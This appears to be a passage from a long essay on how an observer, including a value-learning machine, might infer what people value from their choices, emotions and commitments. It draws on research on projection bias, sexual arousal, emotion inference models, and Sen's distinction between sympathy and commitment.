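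The snack choices give a rough estimate of α. If people choose correctly when they will be as hungry next week as they are now, as Loewenstein and colleagues suggest, then under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 the correct log-odds of choosing junk food are +1.27 for a hungry future and −1.05 for a full one. For hungry people choosing for a full future, the log-odds were −0.32, which is 31 percent of the way from the correct value towards their present tastes, so α is about 0.31. For full people choosing for a hungry future, α is about 0.44. These estimates are approximate because the calculation assumes that everyone has the same tastes.

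A later result casts doubt on the supposition behind it. Read and van Leeuwen came back a week later, at the promised time, and let people choose again. Of the 99 who had picked fruit, about 70 now took junk food, while only about 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. Even among the fruit-pickers who were full on both occasions, 62 percent changed their minds. A misjudged change in hunger cannot explain that, because their hunger had not changed.

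Read and van Leeuwen attribute the switch to the extra weight people give to immediate rewards. Suppose fruit brings 25 units of utility at first and 200 later, and chocolate brings 100 at each time. Someone who counts everything after the present at half its value will choose chocolate for today, by 150 to 125, but fruit for next week, by 112.5 to 100. An observer who sees a person plan calmly and then give in to temptation may therefore attribute to emotion a choice that the extra weight on immediate rewards would have produced anyway.

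### Ordering a coat on a cold day

Projection bias also affects purchases of durable goods. A coat that costs $120 and will give 100 days of wear, worth $1 a day on average, isn't worth buying. But on a freezing day wearing it feels worth $2. A shopper with α = 0.3 then predicts an average of $1.30 a day, or $130 in all, and orders the coat. On a mild day the same shopper might pass up a coat that was worth the money. Loewenstein and colleagues show that these errors balance out if people have only one chance to buy. If people have many chances, and returning things is harder than ordering them, they will buy too much on average, so an observer who relies on orders will overestimate how much people value coats.

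*Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang, 2007) looks for this bias in records of orders for cold-weather items. It estimates that customers were 3.95 percent more likely to return an item if the temperature on the day they ordered it was 30°F lower. The effect is small, but it comes from real purchases, and the customers' own returns are the evidence that the orders were mistakes.

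Weather could also affect purchases without making buyers misjudge their future tastes. *Daily Temperature and Sales of Energy-using Durables* found that shops sell more air conditioners on hot days, and that buyers search less before choosing one. It suggests that memory and attention can account for this. A hot day might remind people of a purchase they already had reason to make, in which case buying would not be a mistake. A reminder alone would not explain the extra returns in the catalogue data, but a cold day could if it made buyers think too much about warmth.

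### Sexual arousal and stated willingness

The best-known experiment on a strong visceral state is also one of the smallest. Ariely and Loewenstein (2006), in *The Heat of the Moment*, recruited 35 male students at Berkeley, 24 of whom answered the same questions in both an ordinary state and a state of sexual arousal. In the aroused condition they masturbated while looking at erotic photographs, and could answer only when they rated their arousal at 75 percent or more. The scale ran from 0 for "no" to 100 for "yes". Some of the average answers were:

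| Question | Not aroused | Aroused |
|---|---|---|
| Would you keep trying to have sex after your date says no? | 20 | 45 |
| Would you drug a woman to make sex more likely? | 5 | 26 |
| Would you always use a condom with a new partner whose sexual history you didn't know? | 88 | 69 |
| Can a woman get pregnant if the man withdraws? | 92 | 92 |

Imhoff and Schmidt, in *Sexual Disinhibition under Sexual Arousal*, point out that careless clicking could produce a similar pattern, because the aroused men had a more complicated task and random answers would pull every average towards 50. But the average answer to the pregnancy question stayed at 92, which counts against this explanation. Imhoff and Schmidt's own experiments also count against it. They played erotic or neutral stories to 84 men and women in one experiment and 86 in another. The erotic stories raised stated willingness on sexual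 questions in both sexes but had no effect on questions about other uninhibited behaviour, although random clicking should have raised those averages too.

Their result is less secure than it looks, because they excluded people who were not aroused by the erotic stories or who reported arousal after the neutral ones. With everyone included, the effect in the second experiment was no longer statistically significant. The Psychologist, a magazine, describes another positive result, on intentions to have unprotected sex, from a study that excluded participants in the same way. People who are easily aroused may differ in other respects from people who are not, so excluding participants after random assignment can create the systematic differences between groups that random assignment is meant to prevent.

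Crosby, Buss and colleagues (2021), in *Sex, sexual arousal, and sexual decision making*, kept all 140 participants in the main comparison and found that an erotic film had no effect on willingness to have coercive or unusual sex. Among those who saw the film, the more aroused were more willing to be coercive, but that correlation has the same weakness. The film also aroused people only to about the middle of the scale, which may not have been enough. The thesis *Love on the Brain* found a smaller effect than Ariely and Loewenstein had, and Kennedy's thesis, *The effect of sexual arousal on risky decision-making*, found no effect on sexual decisions. Strong arousal probably does change what people say they would do, but it is unclear by how much, and 24 men are too few to settle it. Ariely and Loewenstein also acknowledge that they did not observe behaviour, so they could not tell which set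 of answers predicted it better.

### Emotions about the options themselves

An observer can safely treat the sadness caused by the film as irrelevant to choices about the pens, but treating bodily needs as irrelevant is much less safe. Water is worth more to someone who is thirsty, and an observer who corrected for the thirst would underestimate how much they need a drink. In the Amsterdam experiment, the same afternoon hunger was a good reason to want a filling snack right away but no reason to want one a week later. An observer therefore cannot tell whether hunger was relevant to a choice just from knowing that the person was hungry.

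Integral emotions, which are about the choice itself, raise the same difficulty. Anger at a mean offer in a bargaining game is integral, whereas anger left over from a traffic jam is not. An integral emotion can be relevant to the choice, as fear of a dog is if the dog bites, and some philosophers hold that such emotions are themselves judgements of value. To discount an integral emotion, the observer has to show that it was mistaken or out of proportion, for instance because the dog is old and friendly.

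The guilt that Ruth, the invented donor, feels when she refuses a fundraiser is integral too, because it is about the refusal. An observer who calls it a distortion needs a further reason, such as that the guilt rests on a false belief about the charity or that Ruth thinks it excessive. If she had instead given because she was sad after a funeral, the irrelevance argument would apply. Lerner and colleagues knew where their participants' feelings came from because they had chosen the films that produced them, but outside a laboratory the two kinds of feeling are often mixed, and the observer seldom knows how much came from each source.

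A feeling can be relevant to a choice and still be a poor guide to values. Ariely and Loewenstein describe a study that asked people in treatment for heroin addiction how much they would value getting an extra dose of their maintenance drug a week later. Those who had just had their regular dose, and so were not craving, valued the extra one about half as highly as those still waiting for theirs. Craving is about the drug, and it may be a fair measure of the relief a dose brings. But a person can crave a drug and, on reflection, want above all to be free of the craving.

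### Whether calm choices have authority

In the projection bias formula, the accuracy of a choice depends on how closely the person's state when choosing matches their state when the outcome arrives. If a snack will arrive when someone is hungry, they will judge it less accurately on a full stomach than while hungry. Observers who discount emotional choices usually trust calm ones instead, but the formula does not support that as a general rule.

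Calm people make this kind of mistake about pain and danger. Read and van Leeuwen cite an experiment in which people who had never held a hand in ice-cold water greatly underestimated how much it would hurt. Ariely and Loewenstein describe another in which people predicted how much thirst would bother them if they were lost without food or water. Those about to exercise expected it to bother them less than those who had just exercised did. If a walker calmly packs one small bottle of water after a good breakfast, that choice is poor evidence of how much the walker values having water on the mountain.

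People who have not lived through an illness tend to make the opposite error and expect too much misery from it. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people who were not patients rated life on dialysis at 0.39, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health, while dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56. Making the scale more precise widened the gap, so it probably doesn't arise simply because patients use the scale differently. Asking people to think about how they would adapt sometimes narrowed the gap, which suggests that they had been overlooking adaptation. In another study, people waiting for a kidney transplant predicted their quality of life a year ahead. Those who received a kidney were less happy than they had predicted, and those who did not were happier.

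Grief may combine both errors. Suppose a couple in good health agree that whoever outlives the other should sell the house within a month, but the survivor can't bear to do it. When they calmly made the agreement, the couple may have underestimated how much the rooms would matter in the first weeks, or the survivor may be underestimating how different the house will feel in two years. An observer can't tell which decision better reflects what the survivor values just by knowing which was made calmly.

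Calm has advantages in other cases. Ariely and Loewenstein suggest that arousal narrows attention until people lose sight of other goals. The men's answers fit this, since they knew as much about pregnancy when aroused but were less willing to use a condom. The case for calm is even clearer in the questions about coercion. Ariely and Loewenstein suspect that the answers men give when aroused better predict what they would do in the moment, but even if that is right, it would not make those answers a better guide to the men's values. A woman's refusal matters just as much whatever state a man is in, so nothing he learns by becoming aroused could be a reason to ignore it.

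The 2000 version of *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* suggests mandatory cooling-off periods for some purchases. A cooling-off period makes sense for a coat, because the weather will change over two weeks and give the buyer a better idea of what the coat is worth on an ordinary day. But a healthy person who signs an instruction refusing dialysis could wait two weeks and learn nothing more about living with dialysis.

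## Emotion as evidence of what a person values

A father hears that a bus has crashed on his daughter's route home, and he is terrified until she walks through the door. She had caught an earlier bus. His fear is good evidence that he values her safety, even though it rested on a false belief and might have led him to do something foolish, such as driving to the hospital without his glasses. It would be just as good evidence if he had done nothing. An observer who asked only whether the fear distorted his choices would discard this evidence.

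### How things seem to someone who feels an emotion

Many psychologists hold that emotions come from appraisals, which are a person's evaluations of events based on what they want and expect. People feel fear when they judge something to be dangerous, guilt when they judge an act to be wrong, and sadness when they judge something to be lost. Events that have nothing physical in common can therefore produce the same emotion. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) quotes an example in which a parent's death and a child's birth both bring sadness because the person sees a loss in each. An observer who knows both the event and the feeling can try to infer the evaluation.

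Philosophers disagree about what kind of evaluation an emotion is. Martha Nussbaum argues in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001) that emotions are judgements about people and things that matter to a person's flourishing but that the person does not fully control. On her view, the father's fear includes the judgement that his daughter is important to his life. Christine Tappolet compares emotions to perceptions in *Emotions, Values, and Agency* (2016). A dog looks dangerous to a frightened person much as a tomato looks red, and the person does not have to judge that the dog is dangerous.

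The usual objection to Nussbaum's view is that emotions can persist against a person's considered opinion. A passenger who knows that flying is safer than driving may still be afraid for the whole flight. If fear is a judgement, this passenger believes both that the plane is dangerous and that it is safe. Nussbaum can reply that people do hold contradictory beliefs, especially when one of them dates from childhood. Tappolet can answer more easily by comparing the fear to an optical illusion, in which two lines still look unequal after someone has measured them and found them equal. But nobody thinks it unreasonable to see the illusion, whereas the passenger may well think the fear unreasonable and try to get rid of it.

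An observer who accepts Nussbaum's view can treat the fear as showing what the passenger believes. On Tappolet's view, the fear shows only that flying seems dangerous to the passenger, who may still believe it is safe. On either view, the fear suggests that the passenger values staying alive, but it doesn't show that avoiding planes would serve anything the passenger values.

Carruthers argues that the pleasant or unpleasant side of a feeling represents adaptive value, which is roughly how much something helps or harms an animal's chances of surviving and reproducing. If so, a feeling could be accurate and still concern something the person doesn't care about on reflection.

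### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is a white boy travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping Jim means stealing from his owner, Miss Watson, and his conscience torments him as they near free territory. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, and Jim calls after him that Huck is the best friend he has ever had. When two armed men ask Huck whether the man on his raft is white or black, he says white. Afterwards he feels he has done wrong, but realises he would feel just as bad if he had given Jim up.

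Jonathan Bennett, in "The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn" (1974), reads this as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. He treats sympathy as a feeling for another person, distinct from any judgement about what one ought to do. On this reading, Huck acts against all his principles, out of what he considers weakness. Bennett concludes that people should check their principles against their sympathies, but he also thinks principles are useful when sympathy fails.

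Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck is responding to moral reasons without recognising them as such. His time with Jim has shown him that Jim hopes and grieves as other people do, and he has come to see Jim as a person without revising his official opinions. On this reading, Huck holds back because he is responding to Jim's personhood, which is also what makes betraying Jim wrong.

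Both readings fit what Huck does on the river, but other parts of the novel help a little in choosing between them. Later, when Jim is a captive, Huck writes to tell Miss Watson where Jim is. He feels relieved, then thinks back over their journey and tears the letter up, expecting to go to hell for it. He is alone, so the pressure of a face-to-face encounter cannot explain his choice. This supports the idea that his concern for Jim is lasting. But Huck also pities two swindlers when a mob tars and feathers them, even though they had sold Jim. So some of his sympathy is just soft-heartedness, as Bennett's reading would suggest.

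An observer should infer that Huck values Jim and Jim's freedom, because Huck's sympathy recurs in different settings, rests on accurate knowledge of Jim, and outweighs his moral convictions even when he has time to think. The observer should also record that Huck believes helping Jim is wrong, since a model that included only the value or only the belief would misrepresent him.

Huck's sympathy makes him want to help Jim, and his guilt makes helping Jim feel wrong. Both are emotions, so treating emotions as evidence of values doesn't settle which one should guide someone who wants to help Huck. An observer from Huck's home town would probably trust the guilt and call the sympathy a lapse. Modern readers trust the sympathy partly because they know that slavery is wrong, which they didn't learn from Huck's feelings.

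### Working back from a reaction

Psychologists have built models of how people make such inferences. In inverse planning, an observer works out which beliefs and wants would have led a roughly rational person to act as they did. The observer can also use the person's reaction to what happens next. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, call this reverse appraisal. If someone receives a gift and looks both surprised and happy, they probably wanted it and did not expect it. When the outcome itself does not depend on the person's beliefs b and desires d, Bayes' rule gives

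$$P(b,d \mid e,o) \propto P(e \mid o,b,d)\,P(b,d)$$

where e is the emotion and o is the outcome. The observer starts with some idea of what the person is likely to believe and want, then favours the combinations that make the observed emotion likely.

*Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions* (Wu, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people could infer what agents believed and wanted from their emotional expressions. The agents had or had not wanted, expected or caused an outcome. Participants inferred the agents' desires correctly in all of these cases but found beliefs harder. When the agent had only watched the outcome, success depended on whether participants saw only the agent's reaction to the actual outcome or also its reaction to the outcome it had expected. When the agent had caused the outcome, judgements also depended on how probable the action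 was. A related study, *Children's ability to infer beliefs and desires from emotional reactions*, found that children of about six could infer both from whether an agent's expression changed between expecting an outcome and seeing it.

Desires may be easier to infer because a smile or frown indicates fairly directly whether someone got what they wanted, if the observer can read it. Ong and colleagues caution that intense joy and intense distress can look alike, and that people from different cultures read faces differently.

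*Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) presents a more detailed model built around *Golden Balls*, a British game show. Two players promise each other that they will share a pot of money, then secretly choose "split" or "steal". If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Splitting never pays a player more than stealing, yet about half of the real players split.

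The model first infers what a player wanted. Leaving out reputation, a player's utility for an outcome is

$$U = w_M\,v(M - M_0) - w_A\,v(A) - w_D\,v(D)$$

M is the money won and M₀ is what the player expected to win before seeing the pot. A is how much more the player gets than the opponent, and D is how much less. The weights measure how much the player wants money, dislikes taking more than a fair share, and dislikes ending up behind. The function v makes each extra dollar count for less as the amounts grow. Further terms measure how much the player cares what other people will conclude about these weights. The player averages over what the opponent might do and chooses by the Boltzmann rule.

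The model then works backward from a player's choice to the values and expectations behind it. When a player splits, it infers that the player probably cares less about money, dislikes taking an unfair share, and expected the opponent to split too. People who saw the same choice drew very similar conclusions.

Once the opponent's choice is known, the model computes how the player would appraise the result by comparing what they got with what they expected, and with what they would have got if either player had chosen differently. Houlihan and colleagues used predictions by 554 people to learn how these appraisals relate to 20 emotions. For example, a player who splits and loses everything should feel more envy than one who steals and gets nothing, and a player who steals from someone who split should feel more guilt than one who shared the pot.

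They tested the model on predictions by another 1,512 people, who also saw a photograph and a short description of each player. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with these predictions was 0.854. It fell to 0.762 without the inference from the player's choice, and to 0.663 without the social motives. The gap between the full and reduced models was larger when they predicted how a description would change people's expectations. For example, people expected a software engineer who chose to split to feel more envy after losing than a city councillor who had done the same, because they thought the engineer cared more about being taken advantage of. Agreement on these changes was 0.439 for the full model, and 0.089 and 0.116 for the reduced ones.

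These figures are good evidence about how people think emotions work. However, Houlihan and colleagues did not test whether the players felt what observers predicted, and the researchers chose in advance which motives the model could include. Their model also predicts feelings from inferred values, so learning values from feelings takes a further step.

Suppose two players steal, one because she wants the whole pot and the other because she is afraid of being cheated. When they learn that their opponents chose to split, the first is delighted and the second is ashamed. An observer can use these reactions to tell their motives apart, provided that neither player is acting for the cameras.

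### Feelings attached to concepts

Sotala proposes that human values are concepts that have acquired positive or negative feeling because they cover situations in which a person has received rewards. On this view, feelings are part of values as well as evidence of them. In reinforcement learning, a reward is immediate, while a value function estimates how much reward a situation will eventually lead to. Sotala suggests that the brain partly stores its value function in the feelings attached to concepts. A machine could map those feelings and use the map to predict how a person would rank new outcomes.

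Sotala has good reasons for looking beyond choice. In one experiment, children pointed at either a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing they would get the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often pointed at the five. Their choices suggest that they prefer fewer treats, though they were presumably unhappy with the result. Wanting and liking also depend on separate processes in the brain, so a person can feel driven to do something they don't enjoy. Sotala gives priority to liking because wanting alone resembles compulsion, but he calls this a preliminary conjecture.

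Some of Sotala's evidence for the theory also shows why feelings can mislead us about what a person values. Someone afraid of snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then become anxious about any occasion when somebody might suggest going. Sotala compares this spread of bad feeling to the way a learning machine passes value back to earlier situations. But someone who dreads invitations may still value company, and might ask a therapist for help with the dread. Under Sotala's definition, the dread would count as a value unless the person's negative feeling about the phobia outweighed it.

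Huck's case presents a similar problem, since he feels both sympathy for Jim and guilt about helping him. Sotala expects people to resolve such conflicts by thinking through each side until one feels right, and he accepts that the answer may depend on the order in which they consider things. He also admits that his theory does not fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires, and that it is not yet specific enough to yield new predictions.

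### Reward as something to aim for

In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin considers whether a machine should aim at what people find innately rewarding instead of what they have learned to like. He defines a person's reward function as their innate disposition to treat things such as food, injury and some kinds of social contact as good or bad when learning. People learn to like ice cream or a particular friend through these innate responses. Butlin asks whether a life that scored highly on a person's reward function would be good for that person, which is a question about welfare rather than values.

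Butlin sees some reason for optimism. If social rewards require real friendships, a highly rewarding life would contain them, along with good food and little physical suffering. Psychologists also think people are innately motivated to learn and explore, so such a life might include knowledge and achievement.

He also gives three reasons for pessimism. The brain generates reward signals internally, so electrical stimulation might produce a life that scores highly but contains almost nothing of worth. It is unclear whether pleasure is reward or only a signal of it, and if it is reward, a life of pleasant illusions would also score well. The brain also seems to have several systems for learning value, which may not share one reward function, and people may not have reward functions at all.

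De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, offers a way around the first problem. He argues that reward signals are evidence about what the mind is trying to achieve, much as signals from the eye are evidence about distance. Someone who learns that electrical stimulation is producing a feeling can discount it, just as they can discount an optical illusion. He shows that a simple learning process still reaches the right answer if the signals are noisy but correct on average, but not if they are systematically misleading, as when sweetness is taken as a sign of healthy food. An observer who relied on feelings would face the same limit, because observing more feelings only reduces errors that cancel out.

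### Regret, surprise and joy

Armstrong suggests using feelings to supply the normative assumption that behaviour cannot provide. His 2017 post *Normative assumptions* gives the example of someone who has an equal chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone, and who says they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the iPhone. They did not choose the gift, and they might simply like saying those words, so their behaviour is compatible with preferring either one. An observer who assumes that regret reveals what a person wanted can conclude that they prefer the sword.

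Even then, the person might be perfectly irrational. They could want the sword, want to lie about it, and always fail to lie. If the observer also repeatedly sees them trying to get swords, the simplest explanation is that they want swords and pursue them sensibly. This works better than relying on simplicity alone, because the assumption has ruled out many of the reversed accounts.

Armstrong acknowledges that the assumption isn't always true. A person who receives the gift from a beloved but formal relative may express delight whatever is in the box. The observer therefore needs to know when expressions of regret are sincere, and a long list of exceptions weakens the argument from simplicity. One reader of the post added that a person who regretted every choice would reveal nothing about their preferences. Huck comes close to this, because he expected to feel bad whichever choice he made.

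A second post, also titled *Normative assumptions*, distinguishes regret about an outcome from regret about an action. "I wish it hadn't rained" indicates what someone wanted. "I knew it was the wrong decision when I made it" indicates that they failed to act on what they wanted, which is information about their planning. The post also suggests that people use emotion to decide what counts as a bias. Almost everyone calls anchoring on a random number a bias, but a lower offer seems reasonable if the seller has insulted the buyer in front of an audience, because the buyer's pride is at stake. Armstrong proposes teaching a machine to recognise the emotions people consider important before it interprets their answers, though he accepts that different cultures would make different choices.

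Surprise and joy can serve in a similar way, and Armstrong compares their use to temporal-difference learning, a method in which a machine learns from the gap between what it expected and what it found. If V(s) is the value it expected in one situation, r is the reward it receives and V(s′) is the value it expects in the next situation, the gap is

$$\delta = r + V(s') - V(s)$$

When a mouse unexpectedly receives cheese after hearing a sound, the gap between what it received and what it expected is positive, and it comes to expect something good when it hears the sound. Once it fully expects the cheese, the gap is zero. If joy works like this, people will feel little joy about things they can rely on. Someone who wakes up healthy every morning may feel nothing in particular and still value health more than the small lottery win that makes them shout.

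Feelings are also misleading evidence of what people value when people seek out unpleasant ones. Armstrong gives the example of people who deliberately expose themselves to fear by watching frightening films. A machine that took fear as a sign of something to avoid would wrongly infer that they don't want to watch these films. In this case, their choice is better evidence than their fear, since they know the films are frightening and keep watching them.

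### What feelings could reveal about Ruth

Feelings are most useful as evidence where choices don't show what a person values. De Font-Reaulx (2025) observes in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that people care about far more than their actions can show. The father could do nothing about the bus, but his fear was still evidence of what he valued.

To be evidence of what a person values, a feeling must also be more likely under one account of her choices than under another. Ruth, the invented donor, usually gives to a fundraiser in person and usually refuses by letter. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that guilt distorts her gifts and that distance distorts her refusals, and her choices alone cannot change those odds. The morning after a gift, she regrets it. If the observer expects such regret 60 percent of the time when guilt is the distortion and 20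 percent when distance is, her regret raises the probability of guilt from 50 to 75 percent.

But by morning Ruth is again far from the people the charity helps. If distance makes them easy to forget, it could also make her regret the gift. Regret would then be about as likely on either account, so the observer learns nothing from it.

Delight would avoid that problem. Suppose Ruth is delighted to read that a clinic the charity supports has halved deaths among newborn babies. Nobody is watching her or asking for money, so guilt is unlikely to explain her delight, and distance from the clinic would have weakened it. The observer can be fairly confident that she values what the clinic does, but her delight doesn't show whether she values it more than the money she would have to give. Choices are better evidence for that comparison, but the observer could also look at how she feels about a past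 gift after she has visited the clinic and checked her bank balance, with no fundraiser present.

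## Doing what one thinks right instead of what one prefers

A man who returns his neighbour's ladder on an inconvenient Saturday may feel only annoyance. He returns it because he said he would, and he thinks people should do what they say. An observer who looks for a feeling that explains the choice will find nothing useful, and one who assumes that people choose what they prefer will wrongly conclude that he preferred returning the ladder to his other plans.

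### Sympathy and commitment

In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment as ways that concern for others can move people to act. Someone acts from sympathy when another person's welfare affects their own, as when hearing about the torture of strangers makes them ill and they try to stop it. They act from commitment when the news leaves them feeling no worse, but they think torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it.

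Sen regards sympathetic action as egoistic in one sense, because relieving another person's pain also relieves one's own. But Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, points out that altruism can accompany either sympathy or commitment. The two differ in the reason for acting, so the size of the sacrifice doesn't show which one is present. Sen first defines commitment as choosing an act that one believes will leave one worse off than another available act. He then extends the definition to cases where the chosen act happens to be best for the person, provided they would also have chosen it in some circumstances where it was not.

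His other example concerns two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy protests, the second asks which apple he would have taken. The first boy says he would have taken the small one, and the second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, since he got the small one. Sen thinks this reply would be fair if the first boy had been moved by sympathy, because someone who enjoys seeing his friend with the large apple loses nothing when the friend takes it. The first boy's anger suggests that he would have taken the small apple because he thought whoever chooses ought to take it.

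The first boy's anger is weaker evidence of commitment than Sen suggests. He may have wanted the large apple all along and hoped that good manners would get it for him. The economist Geoffrey Brennan also doubts that the example shows commitment. Peacock gives an account in which the boy is following a norm, and argues that commitment is connected with agent-relativity, meaning that a reason can apply to one person and not to another. The rule "Take the smaller one" applies to whoever is choosing, and does not imply that the world is better when the first boy has the small apple.

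### The argument that people choose against their preferences

Sen concludes that commitment separates choice from preference. His argument has five steps:

1. People who act from commitment sometimes choose one option while believing that another would leave them better off.
2. To prefer an option is to believe that one would be better off with it.
3. So people who act from commitment sometimes choose one option while preferring another.
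4. Anyone who reads preferences off choices assumes that people never knowingly do this.
5. So anyone who reads preferences off choices will sometimes get a person's preferences backwards.

The first step is hard to deny, and the third follows from the first two. The dispute is therefore about the second step, and its outcome depends on what "prefer" means:

| What "he prefers A to B" means | Can a man who keeps a costly promise be choosing against his preference? |
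|---|---|
| He chooses A when B is available | No, by definition |
| He believes A is better for him | Yes |
| He ranks A above B, counting everything that matters to his choice | No, because the ranking takes the promise into account |

Sen calls the second meaning the usual one. *Rational Choice Theory, Commitment, and Toward a Rational Basis for Quitting Smoking*, a draft chapter on his argument, describes his warning against sliding from the first meaning to the second.

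Sen thought that a person with one all-purpose ranking might be perfectly consistent and still be a bit of a fool. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) explains that he welcomed John Harsanyi's proposal to give each person two rankings, one ethical and one subjective, but objected that it offered no way to choose when the two conflicted. Sen suggested that people also rank their rankings. The man with the ladder might have one ranking based on his comfort, another that describes his actual choices, and a third based on his ideals. He could place the third above the others and still fail to act on it.

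### Replies to Sen

Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, rejects the second step. Someone can prefer that one party win the Senate while believing that the result won't affect their own interests, or will even harm them. In Hausman's view, economists use "preference" in the third sense, because they assume that preferences, together with beliefs and constraints, determine choices. That assumption would fail if a person's moral commitments affected their choices without affecting their preferences. The man's promise therefore changes his preferences, so that he now prefers to return the ladder.

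This is a good account of what economists need, but it gives little help with inferring values. If everything that influences a choice, apart from beliefs and constraints, does so by influencing preferences, then Ruth's guilt influences her preferences whether it expresses her values or distorts them. Hausman himself calls the concept "a very poor choice if one wants to understand the processes of deliberation".

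Joseph Heath, in *Following the Rules* (2008), keeps the two kinds of reason apart. In his model, people score each action for how appropriate it is and add that score to the expected utility of its outcome:

$$U(a) = EU(a) + N(a)$$

Suppose a free Saturday is worth 6 to the man and returning the ladder is worth 2. If keeping his word adds 5 to the value of returning the ladder, the total is 7, so he returns it. An observer who sees this choice can infer only that keeping his word adds more than 4, and even that requires knowing the other two values.

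In "Construing Sen on Commitment" (2005), Philip Pettit replies that a commitment can change a person's goals, but that people cannot intentionally act on a commitment that serves none of their goals. He argues that acting intentionally means pursuing some goal in the light of one's beliefs. In "Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?" (2005), Sen holds that people can follow rules that go beyond the pursuit of their own goals, even unselfish ones. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he gives the example of an airline passenger who is enjoying the sun but lowers the window shade so that the person in the next seat can play a computer game, which the passenger thinks is silly. Sen says that the passenger is letting someone else pursue a goal, while Pettit would say that the passenger has acquired the goal of letting them pursue it.

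Cudd's *Commitment as Motivation* presents the problem as a dilemma. If the passenger's motive for lowering the shade comes from outside the passenger's own aims, the act does not seem to be fully the passenger's own. If the motive comes from within those aims, the commitment has not displaced the passenger's goals. Cudd's solution is a broader theory of agency that allows for both kinds of motive.

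The dispute makes some practical difference, because a passenger whose goal is to help people play their games would offer to lower the shade before anyone asked, while one who follows a rule about reasonable requests would wait for the request. Pettit could describe the second passenger's goal as granting reasonable requests when they arise, but that goal only restates the rule. On either view, an observer who concluded that the passenger values computer games would be wrong.

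### Keeping preference as a pattern of choice

*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) defends the first meaning in the table, that preference is what people choose or would choose. Critics object that choices don't reveal preferences unless the observer knows what the person believes. Thoma answers that the description of the options can include those beliefs without changing what preference means.

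In an example Hausman discusses, Vincent and Tony both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best, but Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio and wrongly believes it is closed. On Thoma's approach, the economist leaves Pizza Vesuvio off Tony's list of options, so eating at Bella Napoli does not reveal that he prefers it to Vesuvio. Hausman objects that the observer can then no longer see what Tony chose just by watching him, because finding out what Tony believes requires assumptions about what he wants.

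According to Beck, Thoma thinks her approach lets economists keep a clear boundary between their subject and psychology, avoid relying on doubtful theories of the mind, and apply the same theory however people reach their decisions. Beck thinks economists could have these advantages while still treating preferences as mental states, if they defined those states by their effects and made no claims about how they work internally.

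On Thoma's reading, Sen's conclusion does not follow. The man counts as preferring to return the ladder because he returns it, and this implies nothing about his comfort or his ideals. That may be all economists need to predict his behaviour. But they have to treat "returning a ladder" and "returning a ladder when he promised to" as different options, because he might not have bothered without the promise. They must therefore know that the promise matters to him in order to describe his options correctly.

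### A promise and a day at the lake

If preferences are states of mind that people can report, researchers can test whether anyone chooses against them. In *Decisions Against Preferences*, Messerli and Reuter (2019) gave short stories to 115 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants in two of the groups imagined that they had agreed the day before to help an acquaintance or a colleague move furniture at ten in the morning, and that friends called at eight to invite them to a lake for a beautiful summer day. They rated the value of each option from 0 to 10, then said which they would choose. About 31 percent of those who chose to help with the move had rated the lake higher.

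A control group chose between a beach holiday and a trip to a city. The match between ratings and choices differed significantly between this group and each of the other two, so careless answers alone are unlikely to explain the result. But the control story involved neither a promise nor anyone who needed help. A group that had been asked for help but had not yet agreed would have shown how much the promise itself contributed.

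Participants may have taken "value" to mean enjoyment. If so, they could have rated the lake for its pleasures but considered the promise when they chose, without choosing against their overall ranking. Messerli and Reuter therefore ran a second experiment with 98 people, who first read that valuing an event means weighing all its good and bad sides. Among those who chose to help, 36.6 percent in the acquaintance group and 26.3 percent in the colleague group still rated the lake higher. Each group had only about 50 people, so the difference between the two figures may be due to chance.

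The new instructions do not fully answer the objection. Their example was a week's trip to Europe, with new food and good stories as benefits and jet lag, homesickness and a missed work meeting as drawbacks. All of these matter mainly to the traveller, and none is a promise. The question also asked for ratings "independent of how you decide in the end", which some participants may have taken to mean that they could leave the promise out. Messerli and Reuter avoided the words "break my promise" because they thought the phrase would provoke a strong negative reaction, but without it participants may have overlooked that cancelling meant breaking a promise.

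*Can commitments cause counterpreferential choices?* (Messerli and Reuter, 2023) reports three further studies in which people sometimes chose a less preferred option after making a commitment. Together, the experiments are fair evidence that many people ignore a promise when rating an option's value. They are weaker evidence against Hausman, who can reply that such ratings leave out part of what the participants prefer.

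The choices at the lake were imaginary, but people also keep promises that cost them real money. *Promises on the go* describes two field experiments with 406 students at a German cafeteria. In the first, 63 percent of those who had promised to pay back at least half of €4 did so, although they could foresee no penalty for keeping it all. In a control group that made no promise, 22 percent paid money back. In the second, 54 percent kept a promise to put a stamp on a postcard and post it anonymously within a week. Of those whose commitment didn't include the word "promise", 52 percent kept it, so agreeing to the task seems to have mattered more than the word.

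Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the first experiment implies that promising raised the log-odds of paying by about 1.8, from −1.27 to +0.53. The payments fit two descriptions equally well. Hausman would say that the promise changed what the students preferred, while Sen could say that they still preferred to keep the money and that the promise overrode this preference.

### Commitment and weakness of will

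Choosing an option one has rated lower can also be a failure of self-control. Messerli and Reuter report that Donald Davidson defines an act as weak-willed if the person does it intentionally, believes an alternative is open to them, and judges that, all things considered, the alternative would be better. In their example, Larry thinks it better to stay faithful to his girlfriend but tries to seduce his flatmate.

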